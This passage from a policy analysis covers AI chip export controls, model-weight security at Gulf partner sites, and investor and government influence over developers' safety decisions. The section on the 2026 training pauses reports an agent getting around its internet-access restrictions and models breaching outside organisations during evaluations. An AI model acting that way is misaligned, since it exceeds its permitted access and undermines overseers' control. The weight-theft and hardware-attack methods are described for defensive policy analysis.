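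CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal* reports that Commerce carried out a site check and interviews before the listing, and that the Justice Department now leads the investigation. Prosecutors sometimes prefer to delay a listing to keep a suspect from learning of the case. That reason is weaker here, because a cloud company would probably notice that Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Treasury Secretary Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay and said that other agencies had wanted the listing for months.

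The listing requires suppliers to get a licence to send Megaspeed anything covered by American export rules, and BIS will refuse by default. The listing doesn't recover chips Megaspeed already has. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that BIS had left out the footnote it usually adds to extend such bans to foreign-made goods. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. BIS is probably right about the chips themselves, because it kept its separate worldwide rule on foreign-made AI chips when it repealed the Diffusion Rule.

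The Megaspeed case suggests that a company can remain under suspicion for more than two years before BIS restricts it. The case is a poor guide to how G42 would behave, because G42 has far more to lose.

### Checking where the chips are

Chips could provide some of the evidence that investigators lacked. In the simplest scheme, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip must be within about 100 × *t* kilometres of the server.

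Suppose the server is in Singapore. The nearest large Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply from there takes at least 20 milliseconds. If the chip's reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 km and can't be in China. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so the chip can't appear closer than it is. To defeat the check, the owner would have to extract the secret key or tamper with the server.

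Slow networks would cause some false alarms, and an owner could claim that missing chips were switched off or broken, but inspectors would at least know which sites to visit. If every chip Megaspeed bought had been responding regularly from Malaysia, officials could have dismissed the smuggling allegation fairly quickly, and if thousands had stopped responding, officials would have had grounds to act within weeks.

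Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that can estimate a chip's location, but customers choose whether to install it. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for exported AI chips. The UAE rule doesn't require them, and none of the law firms' summaries of the November rule mentions such a requirement. One objection to compulsory checks is that foreign buyers may not want hardware that reports to a server Washington trusts. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over a similar concern in 2025, and Huawei could use this concern to market its own chips elsewhere.

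The larger limitation is that a location check can't identify the user. A chip in Malaysia would pass every check even if a Shanghai company were renting it. BIS needs the operator's records to identify that customer. It can demand them from an American cloud company under American law, but it would probably need the host government's cooperation to get them from G42 or QAI.

### Inspectors and penalties

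BIS has few people for this work. In 2023 Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald of the Center for a New American Security found that BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. It may have more officers there now, but it also has to handle licences for five more countries, read monthly reports and review applications from data centres with Chinese customers.

The size of the Gulf sites makes missing chips easier to detect. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 in 2025 would fit in fewer than 500 racks, which two people could count in a day, and it would be hard to remove a useful number without leaving obvious gaps. Smuggling is easier through companies that buy a few hundred chips at a time and resell them through intermediaries, which is one reason BIS worries more about Southeast Asia. But counting chips wouldn't catch forbidden rental in either region, and an operator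 with tens of thousands of chips could hide the rental of four racks' worth of computing power among its legitimate customers.

BIS can punish countries as well as companies. If a government tolerates evasion, the November rule lets BIS recommend import restrictions, require new licences or lower the country's status in the export control system. These threats are serious for Malaysia or Thailand but less credible against the UAE, where a ban on chips would also stop OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia from completing their own project.

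The April expiry date matters because BIS can end G42's exemption by letting it expire, whereas to stop Megaspeed from buying chips, several agencies had to agree on a listing and BIS had to publish it. If G42 becomes an American company, or BIS renews its approval without a new expiry date, officials who suspected a violation would have to start a case against one of America's most important partners.

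## Whether models and data centres can be protected at partner sites

Even if G42 followed every export rule, a thief could copy a model from an approved chip, or a missile could destroy the data hall. Export controls apply to chips and customers, and since the repeal of the Diffusion Rule they no longer cover models. Protecting the models is up to the developer and its partners.

Partner sites face theft of model weights, tampering with hardware or software, seizure or coercion by the host government, and physical attack. Protecting against one of these threats can make another worse.

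### What changes when a partner runs the site

Theft is a risk at every partner's site, including American ones, because cloud companies run many of the buildings where OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights. At a foreign site, the host government might also help the thief. RAND (2024) lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover. Most of its analysis assumes that a foreign state is working in secret, but it warns that weights will be much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use the power of the state on their own soil. Such a service can order a technician to attach a device to a server without the police intervening.

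This worry is plausible in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported in 2019 that the UAE had hired former American intelligence officers to hack dissidents and foreign governments. The UAE now has much more to lose from being caught, since Washington could stop its supply of chips. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so the UAE might expect not to be caught.

An attacker might tamper with a system instead of copying it, for example by slowing down a training run, planting a flaw in a chip's software or making a model give false answers to certain customers. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, argued that sabotage would matter even if China caught up with American developers. China would then gain less from stealing a model but could still gain a lot by delaying its rival. At a foreign site, more companies handle the equipment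 between the factory and the rack, and local contractors install the power and cooling. A developer can detect changes to the weights by comparing their checksum, a short number computed from the whole file, with that of the original, but altered hardware is much harder to find.

Physical security cannot keep out a host government that sends soldiers. A developer can only make the seized machines less useful, mainly by keeping the keys that decrypt the weights in another country. The host would still have the chips and could run an openly available model on them. A government could also act less conspicuously by coercing staff. An official might demand a password from an employee whose family lives in the country, or threaten not to renew the visas of the operator's staff.

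A model survives a physical attack on a data centre if the developer has a copy elsewhere. The developer still loses computing capacity, and the host country may lose services that its government and banks depend on. The risk depends mostly on where the site is and who is at war.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale ranks a system's protection of model weights by the most capable attacker it could probably stop. RAND based the levels on interviews with about 30 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

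| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop | Examples of added protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying hard, monitoring of staff, two independent layers of security |
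| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers | Encryption while the model runs, hardware limits on output, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Whether a model needs SL4 or SL5 depends on how badly a state wants it. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5.

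The scale covers only theft, so a data centre could reach SL5 and still be easy to bomb. The levels are also approximate. RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

Partner sites matter for theft, even if the developer's own security is excellent, mainly because a model is only as safe as its least protected copy. If a developer keeps its weights at SL4 in California and sends a copy to a building at SL2, a thief will go to the SL2 building.

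RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that a developer could already use proven technology to build an SL5 site for running finished models. Such a site would use one-way data links, fixed software and very few outside connections. RAND recommends this design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would be a poor fit for Stargate UAE, which is supposed to serve agencies and businesses across the country.

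### Where developers stand in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, estimates that frontier developers are at roughly SL3 and have adopted a few SL4 measures. For example, Anthropic lets some of its computers run only approved programs. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though some were well behind. The two estimates suggest modest progress in about a year.

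Both are informed guesses. Anthropic described the protections it introduced in 2025 as aimed at attackers other than states, which fits SL3. But it has removed details of its current protections from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason, and the secrecy would matter less if independent auditors could see the details. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that auditors in older industries draw extensively on non-public information, but that even the best outside assessments of AI do not.

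Security lapses at AI developers in 2026, such as contractors' misuse of Mythos Preview, suggest that the developers' own security is uneven. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took the weights in that case.

SL3, at least, is achievable. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security controls that a developer could put in place in six to 12 months. A company that had started when Stargate UAE was announced in May 2025 could have finished by the time the first chips arrived a year later.

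SL3 protects against criminals and insiders, but not against host governments. A foreign site that holds the same models as a developer's domestic sites therefore needs better protection than those sites appear to have. Neither OpenAI nor G42 appears to have published a security level for Stargate UAE.

### Encrypting a model while it runs

A developer can encrypt weights on a disk or a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can do arithmetic with them. Whoever controls the computer at that moment may be able to copy them. Confidential computing tries to close this gap. In outline, it works like this:

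1. The chip measures the software it is about to run.
2. It signs the measurement with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it to the developer.
3. The developer checks that the chip is genuine and the software is approved.
4. The developer sends a key that only this chip can use.
5. The chip unlocks the weights inside a protected area that the computer's owner can't read.

If confidential computing worked perfectly, G42's technicians could maintain the machines without being able to read the model. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that it would be a major improvement, although it wasn't yet ready for general use.

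This protection is weak against attackers with physical access to the hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for the highest security level, points out that vendors don't claim their commercial products resist physical attacks. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also depend partly on the computer's main processor to keep the weights isolated. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a processor and its memory, and recovered keys that let them forge the kind of proof described in step 2, including for systems with Nvidia chips.

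An attacker needs time with the machine to do this, which a partner's staff have plenty of. Today's confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious administrator or a network hacker, but poorly against a host government that controls the building.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) also doubts that current products would survive sustained attack by a highly capable state. It proposes a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computation on them. Users could send questions and get answers, but the device would run no general-purpose software for an attacker to exploit. Nobody can add this to the chips now arriving in Abu Dhabi, because such security features take years to develop.

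### Keys and limits on outgoing data

A developer can keep its key server in the United States and give each foreign machine a key that expires. If the host seized the building, the developer would stop issuing keys, and the weights would stay locked once the machines restarted. This works only if nobody in the host country can issue a key, because the government could compel anyone who can. It doesn't help if the host keeps the machines running and extracts the weights from their memory.

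Another protection is to use hardware to limit how much data can leave the servers. This slows theft because a frontier model takes up terabytes, while a written answer takes up only a few thousand bytes. Suppose a group of servers sends out a million answers a day at 2,500 bytes each, or 2.5 gigabytes in total. If the limit is twice that, a thief who used all the spare capacity would need 400 days to copy a one-terabyte model, or 200 days if they also blocked every legitimate answer.

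A cap on outgoing data protects a model less well as a site grows. A billion answers a day would come to 2.5 terabytes, so a campus-wide cap high enough to allow them could also let someone steal a model in hours. The operator has to cap each small group of servers separately and watch for a thief who takes a different piece from each. Images and video make the problem worse because they are much larger than text. A network cap also can't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

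### Vetted staff and American operators

Thiergart and colleagues would let nobody be alone in a room with equipment that can access the most sensitive models. Two people with the highest company clearance would always be present and would escort everyone else, including repair technicians. The draft also calls for interviewing applicants and their references, and for monitoring staff continuously once they are hired. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company's vetting, even in the United States, would be enough against a major state, and think government help may be necessary.

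Vetting is harder in the UAE, where most workers are foreigners and an American company can't easily check their backgrounds in a dozen countries. The Emirati security services could do more thorough checks, which would help keep out Chinese or Iranian spies but wouldn't protect against the Emirati government.

Having an American company operate the site reduces this problem, because the people in charge of the machines answer to an American employer. Under the plan announced in May 2025, G42 will build Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. The operators should be able to control the software, keep their own logs and shut the system down. They would still depend on the host for power, cooling, guards and visas. If G42's staff controlled the doors, the operators might not know who had entered a room overnight.

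A treaty could add some legal protection. EnterpriseAM reports that Estonia keeps copies of core government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's permission. Gulf officials have considered similar "digital embassies" for their own data. Washington could ask the UAE for the same promise about American server rooms, which would at least make an intrusion a diplomatic incident. But Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, says that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. Estonia's arrangement works despite this risk because Luxembourg has almost nothing to gain from looking at the data.

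### Keeping the weights at home

The most reliable way to stop someone stealing model weights from a foreign site is never to send the weights there. Users in Abu Dhabi can send their questions to a data centre in Virginia instead, which would add little more than a tenth of a second of delay.

This is also expensive, because the developer would have a gigawatt of chips in Abu Dhabi that couldn't run its best models. It could use the chips for older or less capable models, whose theft would matter less. OpenAI has reserved the right to do something like this, but the UAE agreed to pay for Stargate partly to get the most advanced models. Laws that require sensitive data to stay in the country would also prevent some agencies from sending questions to Virginia.

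Keeping weights at home doesn't protect against distillation, in which a customer anywhere can collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese AI companies of doing this to American models. The imitation is usually worse than the original, though, and the developer can look for suspicious accounts and close them, whereas it can't do anything comparable once weights have been stolen.

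Keeping the weights at home currently looks like the right choice for models that would be dangerous if stolen. The other protections make theft harder, but they all depend on people and hardware that the host can reach. A foreign site could still do useful work with models whose theft the developer could tolerate.

### What is public about the UAE arrangements

The best-known safeguards in the UAE are older than Stargate UAE. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). Microsoft (2024) announced that an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement would govern the companies' compliance with rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. Despite its name, the agreement is between Microsoft and G42, which developed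 it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments.

Microsoft told Reuters the following month that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. This makes the agreement stronger than a voluntary promise, because a tribunal outside the UAE can rule on a breach. But Microsoft would have to bring the case against a company that it partly owns and that has agreed to move much of its technology to Microsoft's cloud, and a fine can't retrieve stolen weights. The companies don't appear to have published the agreement's full text, and it is unclear whether it covers anything that OpenAI and Oracle do at Stargate UAE.

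G42 says advanced American chips will operate inside its own Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed under the guidance of both governments. The measures it lists are physical and digital access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring, and separation of regulated equipment from other equipment. These are sensible, but G42 doesn't say which attackers they are meant to stop.

G42 calls the environment a "gold standard" and says its controls are in line with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of more than a thousand security controls. Each organisation selects the controls it needs. RAND's plan for SL3 and the draft standard for SL5 both draw on the catalogue, so a site that follows it could be at either level.

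Other parts of the system are still plans. G42 intends to give regulators a continuous view of where its chips are and who is using them, and to track computing work with cryptographic records. These measures could help address BIS's concerns about diversion and renting. They would do less to protect model weights, because a log of approved work won't necessarily show that someone attached a device to a server.

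BTW Media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads* suggests what a cautious customer should ask for, including lists of administrators, service logs, incident notices and proof that backups work. It also recommends that contracts separate the responsibilities of G42, its cloud company Core42 and Microsoft. The advice is useful because each company could otherwise assume that another was checking.

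G42 names no outside auditor, and none appears to be publicly known for Stargate UAE. Both governments helped design the safeguards and may inspect them in private, but both want the campus to succeed. Neither has published findings that would let others judge how well the safeguards work.

### The strikes on Gulf data centres

In March 2026 Iran retaliated for American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted, according to The Straits Times.

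Cloud companies divide a region into zones with separate power and networks so that a fire or a power cut in one doesn't stop the others. Iran damaged two of Amazon's zones in the UAE. In September, Amazon said it could not restore access to data that customers had kept only in one Emirati zone, EnterpriseAM reports. A customer with a second copy in another country would have been much safer. A model's weights are easy to back up this way, though the extra copy must also be guarded. Backing up government records abroad is harder when the law requires them to stay in the country.

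Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit the Bahrain site because it "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military". Whether or not this was true, it shows that having an American company run a data centre makes the building a more attractive target for America's enemies, even though it makes theft by the host less likely. Putting the Emirati government's own work there makes it more attractive still.

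In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked. In a war with Iran, the base mostly gives Iran another reason to attack the area, though the planners may have thought it would protect the campus.

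BIS exempted G42 from chip licensing four months after the strikes and set no standard for physical protection. June Park, a political economist affiliated with Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that cloud builders and operators can reasonably debate whether a site's exposure to attack should affect its access to chips. There is a good case that it should, since a missile could destroy hardware that American companies are struggling to buy.

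### The redesign of the UAE campus

Reuters reported in September that the 5 GW campus would probably become a network of data centres across the UAE. Its six unnamed sources included an American official and a Western diplomat, but it could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan. G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned". Both accounts could be accurate, because the sources expected the first phase to continue at its original site with some extra protection. Neither G42 nor the Emirati government appears to have published a new plan since.

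The sources described drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. Some of the buildings might go underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains in the north and northeast.

Burying a data centre protects the chips better than it protects the service. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so a 1 GW site must remove nearly a gigawatt of it, usually through large cooling equipment on the surface. Power lines and substations are also hard to hide. An attacker who can't reach the chips can still stop them by destroying the cooling or power equipment, although the operator could repair a cooling plant sooner than it could replace 100,000 chips.

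Consultants cited by EnterpriseAM put fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers at $5–20 million and advanced security at up to 5 per cent of construction costs. Even 5 per cent of the whole $30 billion reported for the first phase would be $1.5 billion. Air defence and tunnelling could cost far more than these ordinary measures, and Reuters could not determine how the redesign would affect the budget or the timetable.

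### Whether many smaller sites are safer

Splitting the campus across several sites helps against missiles because each missile can hit only one place. If an enemy had a 20 per cent chance of destroying any given site in a war, the UAE would have a 20 per cent chance of losing everything with a single campus. With five equal sites and independent attacks, the average loss would be the same, but the chance of losing all five would be about 0.03 per cent. Real attacks wouldn't be independent, since one campaign could target every site and the sites might share a power grid. Air defences would also have to cover more ground. But the enemy would need more missiles, and some computing power would probably survive.

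More sites make theft more likely, just as more developers do. If each of the five sites held the same model and had a 5 per cent chance of losing it in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 23 per cent. Each site would also need its own guards, vetted technicians and secure rooms. The government rules that Thiergart and colleagues adapt for SL5 require a response within five minutes to alarms in rooms where sensitive material is out in the open, so one central security team couldn't cover the country.

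Dispersal also makes it harder to train a frontier model securely. The draft SL5 standard would keep each protected group of machines with access to the weights inside a single facility, and would require staff to move large amounts of data between facilities on encrypted disks. The draft says it is unclear whether anyone can secure a long-distance network link against a major state. Training across five sites might then be impossible, or at least very different from how developers do it today. Finished models are much easier to run across several sites because each site can answer questions by itself.

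Developers could avoid much of the extra risk of theft by running the most capable model they were willing to place in the UAE at only one or two heavily protected sites, and older or openly available models at the other sites. An enemy would then need fewer missiles to disable the country's best AI, but the developer could restore it from a copy kept in its home country once working chips were available.

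The redesign is also a good opportunity to protect against theft. Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers can't add many SL5 requirements on short notice, because they affect data centre construction and hardware purchases. The structures for the first 200 MW were already up in February 2026, a month before the draft standard came out, but the later sites are still being designed. Their designers could include shielded rooms, controlled entrances and separate equipment for the most sensitive models. Reuters' sources mentioned none of these, and every change they described was for surviving an air attack or keeping the power and cooling on.

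## Whether investors, cloud providers and governments gain a say over a developer's safety decisions

A partner can affect safety without going near a server, by influencing what the developer decides. Developers choose when to release a model, who may use it, which uses to forbid and when to stop a training run. A partner has four main ways to influence these choices:

1. It can hold formal rights, such as a board seat, a veto or an exclusive contract.
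2. It can supply something that the developer can't quickly replace.
3. It can tie the developer to debts or purchases that only rising revenue will cover.
4. If it is a government, it can reward or punish the developer with contracts, permits and laws.

The best evidence of influence would be a safety decision that a developer reversed because a partner objected. Few such cases are public. That may be because partners rarely interfere, but a developer that expects an objection can also drop an idea before anyone outside the company hears about it.

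### What cloud providers' contracts allow

The fullest account of these contracts is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about the three partnerships between them. Its staff could therefore read terms the companies had never published, but the staff blacked out many of those terms in the public version.

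The cloud companies' formal rights were weak relative to their investments. Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon and Google had put $8 billion and $2.55 billion into Anthropic. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, though one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one contract let a cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. The FTC redacted the subjects on which one cloud company could give its views, so the public can't tell whether they included safety.

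The contracts dealt more with how developers release their models. At least one developer could not launch a new model independently before launching it on its partner's cloud, or keep a much better version for its own customers. Such a clause would make it hard for a developer to try out a risky model first on its own service, where it can monitor users directly, but it doesn't require the developer to release the model at all.

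Dependence on one supplier probably influenced developers more than any of these rights did. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019 and seems to have still been moving its software 17 months later. Amazon and Google offer the chips they design only through their own clouds, so a developer that leaves has to rewrite the software that controls the chips. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, warned that such partnerships "can create lock-in". A developer that fell out with its cloud company over safety could have lost a year or more of progress.

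A supplier can influence who leads a developer without having a vote on its board, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to accept. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The staff's threat probably mattered more than Microsoft's money, but it was credible because Microsoft had the chips they would need to continue their work.

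A smaller case involved safety directly. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the two companies' joint safety board had approved it. Microsoft later confirmed the test. It had bypassed OpenAI's safety process rather than overruled it. A partner with its own copy of a model can easily do this.

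### How the contracts have changed

The FTC's documents end in September 2024, and the companies have since rewritten many of the terms its staff reviewed. The table's figures for investment and promised spending come from the FTC's summary of press reports and company statements. The last column lists changes the companies have announced since September 2024.

| Partnership | Invested by early 2025 | Cloud spending the developer had promised | Main changes since |
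|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | Microsoft no longer the exclusive cloud provider; it received about 27% of OpenAI, which promised another $250 billion of cloud spending |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion | Anthropic also agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | Anthropic gained access to up to a million Google chips |

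In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusivity on OpenAI's new computing capacity but kept a right of first refusal, which it gave up in October 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI was also offering its newest model through Amazon's cloud.

Both developers now have several suppliers, so a cloud company that threatened to withhold chips over a safety decision would risk losing the business to a rival. Losing the chips would still hurt the developer, because no other supplier has a gigawatt of unused capacity ready. Some of the suppliers are also competitors. If SpaceXAI declined to renew Anthropic's lease in Memphis, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether SpaceXAI objected to a policy or wanted the chips for its own use.

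Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft also kept the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not say who decides which guardrails are appropriate. If OpenAI judged a model too dangerous to sell and Microsoft disagreed, the outcome would depend on contract language that the public hasn't seen.

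The financial ties have meanwhile grown. OpenAI has promised Microsoft another $250 billion, about 18 times what Microsoft had invested by early 2025. Microsoft's earlier deal reportedly capped its profits from OpenAI at $92 billion. Its shares have no such cap, so it now gains more if OpenAI grows very fast. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI while remaining one of Anthropic's main backers. Amazon is probably less worried about a delay at either company as a result, since customers who leave one may well go to the other.

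### Gulf money and Amodei's memo

Gulf funds, unlike cloud companies, mainly bring cash. In 2024 Anthropic refused to let Saudi investors buy a block of its shares, citing national security. In July 2025 Dario Amodei told his staff in a memo, which Wired obtained, that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar after all.

His main reason was that he thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He also argued that Anthropic had already failed to get the whole industry to keep its distance from Gulf governments. Its competitors were planning huge data centres there, and if Anthropic alone refused the money, it would only fall further behind.

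Amodei acknowledged that the investment would probably enrich dictators and that critics would call the company hypocritical. He also worried that investors who might contribute to later funding rounds would gain "soft power" over Anthropic, making it harder for the company to refuse other requests, such as building data centres in the region. He proposed accepting only narrow financial investments, seeing how much the funds would give without further conditions, and refusing if they asked for more.

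This plan is sensible for the first funding round but becomes weaker by the fifth. An investor without a vote can't order a developer to do anything, but a developer that expects to need another $30 billion next year has a reason to avoid offending whoever might provide it, even if nobody makes a demand. Amodei's promise to hold firm also depends on Anthropic having other sources of money when a demand comes.

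Anthropic has since taken money from Qatar's QIA and Abu Dhabi's MGX. EnterpriseAM also lists investment vehicles linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, and IHC, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, among Anthropic's known backers. No Gulf investor owns as much as 5 per cent of the company, but it is worth over $1 trillion, so even a smaller stake could be worth tens of billions of dollars.

There is no public evidence that these investors have changed a safety decision at Anthropic. In a public essay in January 2026, after QIA had invested and a month before MGX helped lead the next round, Amodei still warned against very large data centres in countries with a weak rule of law. This is a modest sign of independence, because the Gulf funds invested anyway. Independence is harder to judge at OpenAI and xAI, because neither has taken a public position that would so obviously annoy a Gulf investor.

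Anthropic may also need the Gulf less now. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by listing. For comparison, Amodei had thought the whole Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest. Public shareholders put a different kind of pressure on the company, because they can sell as soon as they hear that it has delayed a model.

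### What it costs to stop

Financial pressure can also influence safety decisions even if no investor intervenes. Suppose a developer owns a $30 billion site, about the reported price of Stargate UAE's first phase, and writes off the cost evenly over five years. The site then costs about $16 million a day, and two idle weeks cost about $230 million. A safety team that wants two more weeks of tests has to justify that expense.

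A developer that stops training can reduce its losses by using many of the same chips to answer users' questions. If a pause stopped a fifth of the site's work and the developer found other uses for three quarters of the freed chips, only 5 per cent of the site would stand idle, at a cost of about $12 million over two weeks. The cloud company may also help limit the loss. In a document that the FTC obtained, one cloud company told its managers that it could resell its partner's capacity or use it internally if the partner ran out of money.

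The daily figure is too low in other respects, because it leaves out interest and the sales a developer loses if a new model arrives late. If a company with $40 billion in annual revenue expected a model to increase that by 10%, a two-week delay would postpone about $150 million in sales, and some customers might switch to a competitor permanently. A developer that rents chips usually pays for those it has reserved whether or not it uses them. At the maximum of $15 billion a year, Anthropic's lease from SpaceXAI would cost about $575 million for two weeks.

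The more a developer commits to spend, the more pressure it faces to release models on schedule. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of spending over eight years, or $175 billion a year on average. OpenAI could pay that only if its revenue grew enormously, and a company that depends on such growth can't delay many releases. But the commitment was less firm than it sounded. By February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030, so its partners had evidently left it some room to slow down.

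Much of the borrowing is also indirect. A company such as Oracle or CoreWeave borrows to build a site and repays the loan from the developer's rent. Its lenders have no contract with the developer and no say over its models. But they would care a great deal if the developer missed a payment, and the builder might then press the developer to release something it could sell.

### The training pauses of August and September 2026

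The two leading developers nevertheless stopped some of their training in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that was preparing its latest models for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.) OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted cyber-security evaluations by outside companies and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

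OpenAI stopped again in late September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. This time the company promised to pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with outside tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop despite its purchase commitments. They came in a year when OpenAI was spending about $50 billion on compute, and no cloud company or investor appears to have objected in public.

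They were a fairly easy test, however. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had admitted that its own models had breached three organisations during evaluations. After incidents like these, a partner might well want a pause too, because it could share the blame for the next breach. The developers also stopped only part of their work, and the August pauses lasted weeks. A harder test would be pausing over a danger that hasn't yet caused an incident while a competitor keeps training. Leaving the $30 billion site idle for six months would cost about $3 billion, and the developer would have to justify that to its shareholders without an incident to point to.

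### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, has tried harder than any other partner to change a developer's limits. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses".

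Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but still barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where mistakes could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and couldn't directly see how the military was using the model.

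On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei three days to drop the two limits. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without them. The threats were inconsistent, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told defence contractors to stop doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

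#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for the company. The government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could secretly access models it had already delivered, and its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech, and noted that officials were still discussing work with the company on its new Mythos model. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from another company. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

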